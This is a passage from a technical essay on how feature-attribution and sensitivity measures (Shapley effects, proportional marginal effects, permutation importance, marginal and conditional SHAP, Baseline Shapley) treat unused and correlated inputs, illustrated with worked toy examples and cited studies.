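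At r = 0.5, the two Sobol' indices together give more information about X_2 than its Shapley effect does. Iooss and Prieur note that a total index of zero means the output can be written as a function of the other inputs alone. If such an input also has a positive first-order index, that index must come from its dependence on the others. The Shapley effect combines these two facts into one number, 0.125, which an input that the model uses a little could also have. At r = 1, the Sobol' indices can't distinguish the used input from the unused one, since both have a first-order index of 1 and a total index of 0.

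With more than two inputs, the Shapley effect also depends on coalitions of intermediate size, so it can lie outside the range between S_i and T_i. Iooss and Prieur's example is Y = X_1 + X_2X_3, where X_3 is correlated with X_1 and X_2 is independent of both. If all variances are 1 and the squared correlation is 0.5, the first-order and total indices of X_3 are both 0.25, but its Shapley effect is 0.29. The extra credit comes from the order X_2, X_3, X_1, where adding X_3 both determines the product X_2X_3 and gives information about X_1.

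Iooss and Prieur recommend Shapley effects for finding inputs that an engineer can safely fix at a constant value. In the variance game, learning another input never lowers the explained variance, so no contribution is negative. An effect of zero therefore means the input adds nothing to any coalition, a guarantee that attributions for single predictions lack.

However, an input can have a positive Shapley effect even if the model does not use it. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, and call the credit given to an unused, correlated input "Shapley's joke". An engineer who kept every input with a sizeable Shapley effect could end up studying inputs that do not appear in the model's equations.

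### Changing the sharing rule

Herin and colleagues' remedy extends Feldman's idea from linear regression to arbitrary models. Their proportional marginal effects (PME) still rely on conditional distributions but replace the Shapley value with a proportional rule.

The calculation starts from what is lost when a group of inputs A is unknown:

w(A) = E[Var(Y | all inputs outside A)] / Var(Y)

For a single input this is its total index. Shapley values computed from w equal the ordinary Shapley effects, so changing the game in this way has no effect unless the sharing rule changes too. Under the Shapley value, the presence of player j changes player i's payoff by the same amount as the presence of i changes j's. Under the proportional rule, each changes the other's payoff by the same factor. With two inputs, the result is

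PME_1 = T_1 / (T_1 + T_2)

For Y = X_1 this gives (1 − r²)/(1 − r² + 0) = 1 for the used input and 0 for the unused one, at every r between −1 and 1. An unused input can therefore get zero credit without using the marginal value function or evaluating the model outside the data support.

Herin and colleagues suggest reporting both the Shapley effect and PME. In their example Y = X_1 + X_2, an unused input X_3 has correlation ρ with X_1. Its Shapley effect is ρ²/4 and its PME is 0, so a reader who sees both can tell that X_3 is unused but related to a used input. A total index of zero is enough to show that the model does not need X_3, but PME also provides shares that sum to one.

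PME and Shapley effects can differ even when the inputs are independent and the model uses all of them. For Y = X_1 + X_1X_2 with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, the Shapley effects are 3/4 and 1/4, and the PMEs are 2/3 and 1/3. The values differ because the two rules divide the variance from the interaction differently.

For near-copies that the model does use, PME depends strongly on the coefficients. Take Y = X_1 + 2X_2 + X_3, where X_2 and X_3 have a correlation close to 1 and X_1 is independent of both. From Herin and colleagues' formulas, the results are approximately:

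| Input | Shapley effect | PME |
|---|---|---|
| X_1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| X_2 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| X_3 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

Herin and colleagues count this clearer ranking as an advantage, and it is one if the coefficients come from known physical equations. But if the coefficients were estimated from data, the model X_1 + 1.5X_2 + 1.5X_3 would fit almost equally well and give the two near-copies PMEs of 0.45 each. The ranking would then depend on a difference that is hard to detect in the data.

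Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, compare the two measures on a model of the COVID-19 epidemic in France with nine inputs, which became correlated when researchers calibrated the model to real data. For the total number of reported cases, the Shapley effect attributes 32% of the variance to the probability that an infected person has mild or no symptoms, while the PME attributes 88%. The share attributed to the number of undetected infections at the start falls from 7% to almost nothing. The two measures give similar results for the peak number of patients in intensive care and the date of that peak. The comparison shows how much the choice of measure can change a ranking, but it does not test exclusion, because all nine inputs appear in the model's equations.

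Estimation can weaken the guarantee. If an analyst can draw new values of an unused input while holding the others fixed, the output does not change and the estimated total index is exactly zero. For their other case, a model of radiation doses from CT scans, Foucault and colleagues had only a fixed table of data, so they estimated the indices from similar rows. Similar rows also differ slightly in the inputs the model uses, so an unused input would seldom have an estimated index of exactly zero. Foucault and colleagues found it reassuring that all eight inputs of the CT model received positive PMEs, since the model uses all eight. But an unused input would usually receive a positive estimate too, so a positive estimate from this method is weak evidence that the model uses an input.

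### What does exclusion mean for perfect copies?

If X_2 is an exact copy of X_1, the models f(x) = x_1 and g(x) = x_2 give identical outputs on every case that can occur. A regression on both features determines only the sum of their coefficients. Grömping's assumptions rule this case out, as do those of Herin and colleagues, who assume that no input is a deterministic function of the others.

They need the assumption because they define an unused input by the output, not by the model's formula. A set of inputs counts as unused if the output can be computed without it. Each copy passes this test on its own, but the two together fail it because computing the output requires at least one of them. So there is no single largest set of unused inputs to which exclusion could apply. If every input that can be dropped on its own received zero, both copies would receive zero, and the shares could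 no longer add up to one.

When the two inputs are exact copies (r = 1), the two-input PME formula becomes 0/0. Herin and colleagues' general formula replaces the zeros with the same tiny positive number and lets it shrink toward zero, which gives each copy 1/2. At r = 0.999 the used input still gets 1 and the unused one 0, so the PME scores jump at r = 1. The Shapley effects move smoothly to 1/2 as r approaches 1.

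When X_1 and X_2 are always equal, exchanging their labels leaves the joint distribution of inputs and output unchanged. Any measure that depends only on this distribution and treats all inputs by the same rule must therefore give both copies the same score, so the jump does not come from a defect in one formula. The measure can give each copy full credit, as the first-order index does, half, as the Shapley effect does, or none, as the total index does. To give 1 to the used copy and 0 to the other, a method has to evaluate f on inputs where the two differ, and such inputs never occur in the data.

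### Permuting a feature or leaving it out

Another family of measures scores a feature by how much worse predictions become without it. Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced in 2001, keeps the model fixed and shuffles one feature's values across the rows. The score is the increase in prediction error. Conditional permutation importance also keeps the model fixed but replaces the feature's values with new draws from their distribution given the other features. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) removes the feature, trains a new model on the remaining features and compares the errors of the two models.

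For Y = X_1 and the model f(x) = x_1, all three measures give the unused feature X_2 a score of zero at every r. The used feature's score depends on the measure. With squared error and variance 1, it is:

| Measure | Score of X_1 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation | 2(1 − r²) | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| LOCO | 1 − r² | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

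Shuffling replaces X_1 with an unrelated draw from the same distribution, and the squared difference between two such draws averages 2. Conditional permutation draws only from values that are plausible given X_2. If X_2 is an exact copy of X_1, the only plausible value is the original one, so nothing changes. LOCO refits the model without X_1, and the new model uses X_2 instead. With an exact copy, it predicts just as well.

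At r = 1, conditional permutation and LOCO give both features a score of zero, although together the features determine the outcome completely. This is the opposite of Shapley's joke, because the two measures give no credit to the only feature the model uses. Even at r = 0.99, the LOCO score of X_1 is only 0.02, although removing both features would raise the error by 1.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, prove that for squared error and the best possible predictor, E[Y | X], the LOCO score and half the conditional permutation score both equal E[Var(Y | all features except X_i)]. Dividing this quantity by the variance of Y gives the total Sobol' index, which is also the drop in R² when the feature is left out. For linear regression, this drop is the "usefulness" in Darlington's 1968 overview.

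The equality concerns the best possible predictor and need not hold for a particular trained model. Conditional permutation evaluates only the trained model, while LOCO also uses a second model, which may have learned something different. Molnar therefore regards the two as answers to different questions. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that a trained model is only a stand-in for the process that generated the data, and that both measures estimate the same property of that process. Their position suits a scientist studying the data better than an auditor, who needs to know which columns a particular model uses, even if the best predictor would ignore them.

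Reyero Lobo and colleagues also propose a minimal axiom, which requires a score of zero exactly when a feature gives no information about the outcome beyond the other features. Shapley-based importance violates it. In their simulation, two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.6, and the outcome depends on only one of them. The Shapley method still gives the other a positive score, and its theoretical share is 18% under Iooss and Prieur's formula. Reyero Lobo and colleagues regard such scores as a source of false discoveries. But like exclusion, their axiom is incompatible with dividing the full explained variance between two exact copies, because neither copy gives information beyond the other and both must therefore score zero.

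They avoid the conflict by assuming, like Herin and colleagues, that no feature is an exact function of the others. Verdinelli and Wasserman tried to correct the low scores of near-copies by dividing the unnormalized total index by the average variance that X_i still has once the other features are known. In a linear model this restores the squared coefficient, so for Y = X_1 the used feature scores (1 − r²)/(1 − r²) = 1. At r = 1 this formula also becomes 0/0. They call the loss of importance through correlation "correlation distortion", but Foucault and colleagues use the same term for Shapley's joke.

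Ordinary permutation still gives 2 and 0 for exact copies, because it runs the model on combinations in which the copies differ. The model's outputs on those combinations may be unreliable. The scores also depend on how training happened to divide the model's reliance among the copies. Suppose a model averages k identical copies, so that f(x) = (x_1 + ... + x_k)/k. Shuffling one column changes the prediction by 1/k of the change in that column, so each copy scores 2/k². With ten copies, each scores 0.02 and would look unimportant, even though the model uses all ten. A model that uses only one copy makes the same predictions on all real data, but that copy scores 2.

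Scoring the copies as a group avoids these low scores. If an analyst removes all the copies at once, or shuffles them together so that they stay equal, the error rises by the full amount. Reyero Lobo and colleagues suggest filtering out repeated features beforehand or choosing one representative from each group. Both approaches measure how much the shared information matters, but they do not show which copies the model uses.

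## Why might an unused feature have to score zero?

Finding out which of two copies a model uses requires changing one input and leaving the other alone. Janzing and colleagues base their case for a zero score on this operation. They argue that an attribution should measure how the output responds when an input changes, and changing an unused input has no effect. Sundararajan and Najmi derive the same requirement from axioms about the model.

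### Setting an input and observing a feature

Janzing and colleagues start from a standard distinction in the study of causes. Suppose an unobserved factor Z influences X_1, X_2 and X_3, and all three influence an outcome Y. Among cases where X_1 happens to equal x_1, the other two features also tend toward particular values, because Z affects all three. Part of the difference in Y then comes from X_2 and X_3. If an outside action sets X_1 to x_1 instead, the other two keep their usual joint distribution:

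E[Y | do(X_1 = x_1)] = the average of E[Y | x_1, x_2, x_3] over the joint distribution of X_2 and X_3

Averaging over the distribution of X_2 and X_3 given X_1 = x_1 would give the expectation for observed cases. The intervention removes the dependence between X_1 and the other two features but keeps the dependence between X_2 and X_3.

This formula depends on what causes what. If X_1 also influenced X_2, setting X_1 would shift X_2 and the formula would be wrong. Explaining the mortality model might therefore seem to require knowing how waist, income and blood pressure affect one another. Janzing and colleagues avoid this by splitting each feature into two variables. One is the true feature, which belongs to the person, and the other is the input, which is the number the program receives. Normally the two are equal, but an intervention on the input can make them differ. The argument then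 has four steps:

1. The inputs cause the output, because the program computes the output from them.
2. Treating the features in S as known means setting their inputs to x_S.
3. Inputs do not influence one another. Typing a new number into one field leaves the other fields as they were.
4. The remaining inputs therefore still equal the true features and keep their joint distribution in the population.

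It follows that

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where Y is now the program's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function.

In the earlier model that uses only the waist, learning that someone's BMI is two standard deviations above average raises the expected prediction by 1.6, but entering that BMI in randomly chosen people's records changes none of their predictions.

Steps 1 and 3 are facts about programs, but step 2 is a choice, and the conclusion depends on it. "BMI is known" could also describe an observer who has learned a person's BMI and wants to guess what the model will predict. For that observer, the conditional expectation is correct. Janzing and colleagues choose the other meaning because they want to know what each input does to the output. Their argument shows that the marginal rule is right for this question, but not that everyone who asks for an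 attribution is asking it.

Contrary to the usual view of SHAP, Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal expectation is the right concept, though Lundberg and Lee had used it only as an approximation to the conditional expectation. They also conclude that researchers such as Aas, Jullum and Løland, who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately, were making it worse.

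The idea is older than this dispute. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, proposed in 2016 to measure an input's influence by replacing its value with an independent draw from that input's own distribution:

influence of i = Q(X) − Q(X with input i redrawn)

Q can be any summary of the system's behaviour, such as one applicant's chance of being hired, the hiring rate among women, or the gap between two groups. An input that the system ignores has zero influence, however strongly it correlates with the others. For example, gender has no influence on a moving company's system that uses only lifting ability. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that this work contains all their ideas "at least implicitly".

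The two approaches differ when several features are absent. According to Merrick and Taly, the method of Datta and colleagues draws each absent feature separately, whereas the marginal rule draws them together from one case. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this difference changes even the sum of the attributions. Suppose the model outputs x_1·x_2 and the cases (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common. The average prediction is 0.5 when the features are drawn together and 0.25 when they are drawn separately. The prediction for (1, 1) is 1, so its attributions add up to 0.5 under the marginal rule and 0.75 with separate draws.

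### Experiments with linear models

Janzing and colleagues also tested the two rules numerically on linear models. They took α_j(x_j − E[X_j]) as the true attribution of feature j, where α_j is the feature's coefficient, and measured how far each rule's attributions were from this value.

In the first simulation, three normally distributed features had a random covariance matrix, and the model ignored one of them. The researchers ran it 1,000 times, with new coefficients and a new case in each run. The second simulation had ten features, of which the model ignored three.

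The third experiment used a public dataset of smartphone sensor readings for recognizing human activities, with 561 features and 10,299 cases. In each of 1,000 runs, the researchers picked four features at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and explained its prediction for a random case. They did not know the distribution of these features, so they estimated the conditional expectations by giving more weight to cases similar to the one they were explaining.

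Janzing and colleagues presented the deviations from the benchmark as histograms and concluded that the marginal rule is the better choice. But for a linear model their benchmark is the marginal attribution itself, so with exact averages the marginal rule would have zero error in every run. The small errors that remain come from estimating the averages from a sample. For an unused feature even these errors vanish, because they are multiplied by a coefficient of zero. This explains why the most precise marginal results in their report came from the features with zero coefficients.

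The conditional rule's deviations come mostly from a difference between two definitions. For two normal features with variance 1, the deviation equals the transfer term in Rozenfeld's formula. In the sensor data, errors in estimating the conditional expectations also contribute.

Janzing and colleagues justify their benchmark by noting that anyone can see what a linear model does by looking at it. That is true, but the justification assumes that an attribution should describe how the model responds to its inputs, which is the point in dispute. A researcher who took the conditional formula as the truth could run the same simulations and conclude that the marginal rule is wrong. The experiments show how much the two rules can differ, but they are not independent evidence for either.

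### Axioms about the model

Sundararajan and Najmi argue, without using causal language, that an unused feature should score zero. Sarpong and Commey trace the axioms for attribution methods to Shapley's work on cooperative games and to a 2017 paper by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan that introduced Integrated Gradients. That method follows a straight line from a reference input, the baseline, to the input being explained, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. Its axioms apply directly to the model f, since there is no separate game v. Sundararajan and Najmi apply axioms of this kind, including the dummy axiom for models, to Shapley methods.

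Proponents of this requirement consider it natural that a feature the model never refers to should get zero, and they also give a practical reason. Suppose a fairness rule forbids a model from using a certain feature, and the model complies. An auditor who sees a large conditional attribution for that feature, like the half of 22.5 that x gets in the earlier example with the model y², would wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it.

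Sundararajan and Najmi use the same example to argue that the conditional rule violates linearity, the axiom that a variable's attribution in the sum of two models should equal the sum of its attributions in each. The second model outputs x, which is 5 in the rare case (5, 5) and 1 in all others. If we explain y² as a function of y alone and x as a function of x alone, y gets 22.5 from the first model and nothing from the second. The combined model y² + x predicts 30 at (5, 5) and about 3.5 on average. Each variable gets half of the difference, 13.25, so y gets much less than the 22.5 that linearity requires.

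However, this comparison uses different feature lists for the separate models and the sum. If x and y are both on the list throughout, y gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, for a total of 13.25. The conditional rule is linear as long as the list stays fixed, because v(S) is an average of predictions and the Shapley value is linear in v. The example is another failure of the dummy axiom, since adding an unused variable to the list reduces the credit given to a used one. This can still matter in practice for random forests. A forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, but explaining each tree by only the features it uses and averaging the results may not give the forest's conditional attributions.

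Another example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows that correlation can also distort the score of a feature the model does use. The model is f = 100x + y, and the cases (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising y always raises the output, so y's attribution should rise too. They call this requirement demand monotonicity.

| Case (x, y) | Conditional attribution of y | Marginal attribution of y |
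|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +16.1 | −0.67 |
| (1, 1) | −7.9 | +0.33 |

Under the conditional rule, y gets a high score when its value is low. This happens because y is 0 only when x is 1, so learning that y is 0 also tells us that x is high, and x has a far larger effect on the prediction. A reader of these scores could easily conclude that raising y lowers the prediction.

### Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi favour a method that uses no distribution. Baseline Shapley replaces each absent feature with its value in a chosen baseline input x':

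v(S) = f(x_S, x'_rest)

For the model f(x) = x_1, the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), x_1 gets an attribution of 1 and x_2 gets 0. An unused feature always gets zero because switching it from its baseline value to its actual value never changes the output.

With continuous inputs, infinitely many methods satisfy efficiency, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, so more axioms are needed to single out one method. Sundararajan and Najmi add demand monotonicity and affine scale invariance, which means that changing a feature's units or zero point, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the attributions. They prove that, under some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies all six axioms.

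The proof turns attribution into a cost-sharing problem from economics, in which agents demand quantities of a good and split the cost of supplying them. Scale invariance allows the features to be shifted and flipped so that the baseline is zero and no feature value is negative. Linearity allows the model to be written as the difference between two functions that never decrease in any feature. Each function can then be treated as a cost, and a theorem by Friedman and Moulin determines how to share it. Splitting the model into these two functions assumes that its derivatives are bounded. Tree models don't meet this condition because their outputs jump, but the Baseline Shapley formula still works for them.

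Results from cost sharing do not automatically carry over to attribution. In cost sharing, for example, the baseline is always zero and nobody pays a negative share. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) criticizes the original uniqueness claim for Integrated Gradients because it relies on cost-sharing results without proving that they carry over. Sundararajan and Najmi's proof for Baseline Shapley at least handles the difference in baselines explicitly.

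The theorem assumes the dummy axiom, so it gives no reason to accept that axiom. It also covers only methods that take a model, a case and a baseline, so anyone who thinks an explanation should reflect the distribution of the data will not accept its starting point. Even those who accept the dummy axiom can use Integrated Gradients instead. It also gives an unused feature zero, and it is the unique method if a proportionality condition replaces demand monotonicity. For the model (x_1 + x_2)³, the baseline (0, 0) and the case (5, 1), Baseline Shapley credits x_1 with 170 and x_2 with 46, while Integrated Gradients credits them with 180 and 36.

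The theorem supports the marginal rule only indirectly. Merrick and Taly prove that a marginal attribution is the average of the Baseline Shapley attributions over baselines drawn from the data. Sundararajan and Najmi note that this averaging preserves the dummy axiom, linearity and demand monotonicity but can break symmetry. In their example, the model is x + y, where x is 2 with probability p and otherwise 1, and y is independently 2 with probability q and otherwise 1. At the input (2, 2), x gets 1 − p and y gets 1 − q, although the model treats the two variables alike.

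Janzing and colleagues do not regard this as a defect. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the value 2 is common for x and unusual for y, so y accounts for more of the difference between this prediction and the average. Their reply is convincing for attributions that explain a deviation from the average. Someone who wants to treat the two variables equally can choose a single baseline in which both have the same value.

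### What a guaranteed zero leaves open

The guarantee means that if an exact calculation gives a feature a non-zero marginal attribution for any case, the model uses that feature. The converse does not necessarily hold, because a feature the model uses may still score zero.

Even if every unused feature must score zero, a feature that scores zero may still be used. Under Baseline Shapley, a used feature scores zero whenever its value equals the baseline value. Averaging can also bring a used feature's score close to zero. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour. The marginal attribution of the hour of day was only 3, compared with 47 for temperature. But when they compared the prediction with one reference case at a time, the hour had the largest attribution in absolute value in over 60% of the comparisons. Its positive and negative attributions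 nearly cancelled in the average.

Requiring a zero for unused features also does not determine the scores of the features the model uses. Merrick and Taly prove that an unused feature gets zero for any reference distribution, provided that the references are drawn without depending on the known features. The references could be the whole population, a uniform spread over all possible inputs, or a selected group. In one of their examples, a model that predicts loan defaults gave a rejected applicant a score of 0.28. The attributions of credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio were all 0.00 to two decimals relative to all applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 relative to accepted applications.

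A larger attribution also doesn't always mean that the model responds more strongly to a feature. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the models √x + y and x + y, where x is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 and is independent of y. The second model responds more strongly to x everywhere. But at x = 2, the attribution of x is about 0.03 in the first model and zero in the second, because 2 is the average of x.

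### Features that are irrelevant to one prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, make a stronger demand than the dummy axiom. They call a set of features sufficient for a prediction if keeping those features' values fixed guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

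In their example, the model outputs x_2 if x_1 = 1 and x_3 if x_1 = 0. All three features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the conditional and marginal rules agree. For the input (1, 0, 1), the model outputs 0. The values x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0 guarantee this output and form the only minimal sufficient set. The feature x_3 is therefore irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 1/8.

The dummy axiom does not apply, because the model uses x_3 whenever the switch, x_1, is 0. The credit comes from coalitions that contain x_3 but not x_1, because learning that x_3 = 1 raises the expected output while x_1 is unknown but has no effect once x_1 is known to be 1.

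Conversely, a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero. For the case (1, 1, 1), the output is 1, and the minimal sufficient sets are {x_1, x_2} and {x_2, x_3}. The switch is relevant because it appears in one of these sets, but its Shapley value is zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel.

Baseline Shapley has the same problem. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), the attributions for the case (1, 0, 1) are −1/2 for x_1, 0 for x_2 and +1/2 for x_3. The irrelevant feature gets a large score, while x_2, whose value the model outputs, gets zero because it equals its baseline value.

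*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of features that is three or more. With four or more, an irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. In one example, the model outputs 1 if x_4 = 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1. When all four features are 1, the output is 0. The first three values guarantee that output whatever x_4 is, so x_4 is irrelevant, yet it scores 0.17 while each of the others scores −0.12. The paper discloses that NeurIPS did not accept it, but the examples are small enough to check by hand.

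Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable for explaining predictions. Their examples support only the narrower conclusion that a Shapley score does not indicate whether a feature belongs to a minimal sufficient set. The Shapley value averages over cases where other features are unknown, and in some of those x_3 does affect the expected output. A rejected applicant who asks which facts were enough to produce the decision needs the sufficient sets themselves, which neither the conditional nor the marginal rule supplies.

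As an alternative, Huang and Marques-Silva suggest listing all minimal sufficient sets and scoring features by how often they appear, with more weight for smaller sets. An irrelevant feature then always gets zero, and so does an unused feature, because removing it from a sufficient set leaves the set sufficient. This method can take a lot of computation, because the number of minimal sufficient sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

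## Why might a correlated feature deserve a share of the credit?

According to the information view, a feature deserves credit if learning its value changes what one should expect the model to predict, whether or not the model's formula contains that feature.

BMI qualifies for a share of the credit in the mortality model because it provides information about waist size. The conditional value function quantifies this idea by defining v(S) as the output that an observer who knows only the features in S should expect.

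### Guessing the prediction from partial knowledge

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland want v(S) to be close to the actual prediction f(x) when only the features in S are known. They use the conditional expectation because it has the smallest expected squared error of all guesses based on those features. In the earlier example with normal features and r = 0.8, an observer who knows only the BMI can guess the model's output with a mean squared error of 0.36. Under the marginal rule, the guess is always the average, whatever the BMI implies about the waist, and the mean squared error is 1.

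Aas, Jullum and Løland ran simulations similar to those of Janzing and colleagues, but treated the conditional attributions, rather than the marginal ones, as the truth and measured each method's error against them. In one simulation with ten skewed, correlated features, the mean absolute error was 1.18 for Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, which uses the marginal rule. The best conditional method had an error of 0.20. Much of Kernel SHAP's error comes from the difference between the two definitions, so the result is no more independent evidence for the conditional rule than Janzing and colleagues' experiments were for the marginal rule.

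Another of their set-ups shows how much credit an unused feature can receive. Ten normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1 all have the same correlation with one another, and the outcome is the sum of the first nine plus noise. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, the fitted model has exactly the right coefficients, and every feature equals 1 in the case being explained. The model's prediction is 9, and its average prediction is 0. If the observer learns the tenth feature first, the expected value of each of the other nine rises to 0.5, so the expected output rises by 4.5. The tenth feature adds less if the observer learns it later, and nothing if the observer learns it last. Averaged over all orders, it receives a credit of 0.71, while each feature the model uses receives 0.92.

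Yet Aas, Jullum and Løland also defend the null-player axiom, arguing that a non-zero score for a feature with no influence on the prediction "would be very odd". Their position is consistent only if "influence" includes what a feature reveals about other features. A reader who takes influence to mean the effect of changing an input will find the score of 0.71 odd too.

### Indirect influence

In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) count effects that run through other features as part of a feature's influence. Their main example is redlining, in which a lender leaves race out of its decisions but uses postcodes, which are strongly linked to race in a segregated city. Shuffling the race column would change none of the lender's decisions, but race still influences them indirectly through the postcode.

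To measure this influence, Adler and colleagues alter the other features until they no longer reveal the feature under study, while changing the data as little as possible. Suppose the model uses neighbourhood income, and the 80th percentile of that income is 30,000 in one racial group and 50,000 in the other. The method gives people at the 80th percentile of either group the value 40,000. After the same adjustment at every percentile, the two groups have identical income distributions, but people keep their rank within their group. The indirect influence of race is then

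accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the altered data

The model stays the same throughout. Because the method alters one feature at a time, it can miss information that only a combination of features carries. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot guarantee that it removes all influence.

They tested the method on 6,000 artificial cases, split evenly between two classes. Feature A was the row number, B was twice A, and C was minus A. The other two features were a random number and a constant. A decision tree separated the classes perfectly with a single split on A. The table shows the tree's accuracy after each feature is removed, so a lower number means more influence. The middle column comes from an earlier method by Henelius and colleagues, which shuffles features at random.

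| Feature removed | Shuffling | Adler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Random number | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Removing B or C with the new method reduces the tree's accuracy to little better than guessing, although the tree uses neither feature. Removing the random number also lowers accuracy by four points, which Adler and colleagues attribute to its values identifying individual rows. Unique values caused a similar problem in the diabetes data by making every feature behave like a copy of every other.

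American census data record education twice, once in words and once as a number. A decision tree predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and removing the information in either column lowered its accuracy to 0.65.

In both tests, each copy receives almost the whole effect instead of a share of it, and the first-order Sobol' index treats copies the same way. So one can accept that an informative feature deserves credit without accepting that copies should split that credit. Shapley values split it because of two axioms. Efficiency fixes the total, and symmetry gives equal scores to features that contribute the same information to every coalition.

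### Many formulas, the same predictions

A model's formula can be partly arbitrary, which also supports the information view. Suppose a clinic records height in centimetres as x_1 and in inches as x_2, so that x_1 − 2.54·x_2 = 0 for every patient. Adding this difference to any of a model's inputs changes the formula but not the predictions for real patients. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) generalize the point in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If n features can vary in only d independent ways, there are n − d such expressions that equal zero, and a modeller can add any of them to any of the n inputs.

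Formulas that agree on every feature combination that can occur have the same conditional attributions, because the conditional rule runs the model only on those combinations, but their marginal attributions can differ. Frye and colleagues conclude that conditional scores reflect how much a model depends on the information in a feature, not how its formula uses the feature. They also reject marginal scores as a sound measure of the formula, because the marginal rule runs the model on inputs unlike its training data.

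The argument that the formula is arbitrary is a good one when the choice between two columns was an accident of training, but it is weaker when the columns can stop matching. If the clinic's software starts to record inches incorrectly, the error will cause wrong predictions in a model that uses inches but not in one that uses centimetres. An engineer repairing the system needs to know which column the model uses.

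Frye and colleagues also examine what conditional scores mean for a model that predicts as well as possible. Suppose the model outputs the true probability of an outcome y given all the features, f(x) = p(y | x). Averaging this over the unknown features, given the known ones, yields

v(S) = E[p(y | X) | X_S = x_S] = p(y | x_S)

The value of a coalition is now the probability of the real outcome given the known features, so the formula no longer includes the model. A feature receives credit for helping to predict the outcome, even if the model gets the same information from another column.

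They tested this result on survey data about drug use. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted whether a person had ever taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the person had taken ecstasy or mushrooms. It was right for 82.2% of the test cases, and the larger class made up 57% of the data. With only ten binary features, many people share the same answers, so they could estimate conditional expectations by drawing people who matched on the known features. For each feature, they averaged the attributions for the probability the forest assigned to each person's actual answer. These averages divide the forest's accuracy above a baseline among the features.

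The researchers then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and computed Shapley values, using each forest's accuracy as the value of its subset. These scores agreed with the conditional scores of the original forest. Conditional attributions of one fixed model can therefore approximate how much each feature would improve prediction if the model were retrained, even when the model is imperfect.

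Retraining lets each new forest use whatever features remain, so the experiment measures how useful a feature is for the task, not which features the original forest used. The agreement therefore does not show that conditional scores describe the original forest better than marginal scores do. The experiment also does not test an unused feature, because the original forest had access to all ten.

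Frye and colleagues also measured how well each value function predicts the forest's output from partial information, as Aas, Jullum and Løland require. They averaged the squared error over cases and coalitions, weighting the coalitions as in the Shapley formula. The error was 0.0634 for the marginal rule and 0.0436 for the conditional rule. The conditional rule was bound to have the lower error, since the conditional expectation minimizes squared error by definition. The size of the difference shows how much information the marginal rule discards in this dataset.

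### The mortality experiment

The experiment with the mortality model shows what happens when a feature the model does not use is included in the explanation. Chen and colleagues used data on 25,535 people from the American national health survey of 1999 to 2014. The survey organizers had established in 2015 which of these people had died. The researchers trained a linear model on age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Its AUC was 0.772, so in 77% of pairs of one person who died within five years and one who did not, it gave the higher risk to the person who died.

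They computed conditional attributions for the four features and then again with BMI as a fifth. Both times, they used the sample means and covariances and assumed that the features were normally distributed. With four features, the correlations made the conditional scores slightly different from the marginal ones. With five, BMI received substantial scores, and the other features became relatively less important.

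Both calculations used the same model, people and predictions, so the list of features alone caused the change. Each person's five scores add up to the same total as the four did, so any credit given to BMI has to be offset by changes in the other scores.

The experiment shows that BMI carries information about the model's output, even though the model cannot respond to BMI. It does not show that BMI affects survival. The size of BMI's scores depends on the assumption that the features are normally distributed. If the relationship between BMI and waist size is curved, the true conditional expectations will differ from the calculated ones.

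Chen and colleagues suggest that such scores could reveal when a model depends on a sensitive feature that its developers deliberately left out. They acknowledge that a simpler correlation analysis could also find the features that stand in for it. For example, an analyst could plot the model's output against BMI to see how the two vary together. The conditional attribution combines this relationship with what BMI adds when some other features are known.

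The Shapley value averages over different states of knowledge regardless of which one the reader is in, and this is a difficulty for the information view. As with any unused feature, all of BMI's credit comes from coalitions that lack at least one feature the model uses. These coalitions correspond to imagined observers with an incomplete record. Some real people are in that position, such as a patient who knows his BMI but has never measured his waist. But for an analyst who can see the whole record, BMI is not informative about the output.

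### How the list of features changes the scores

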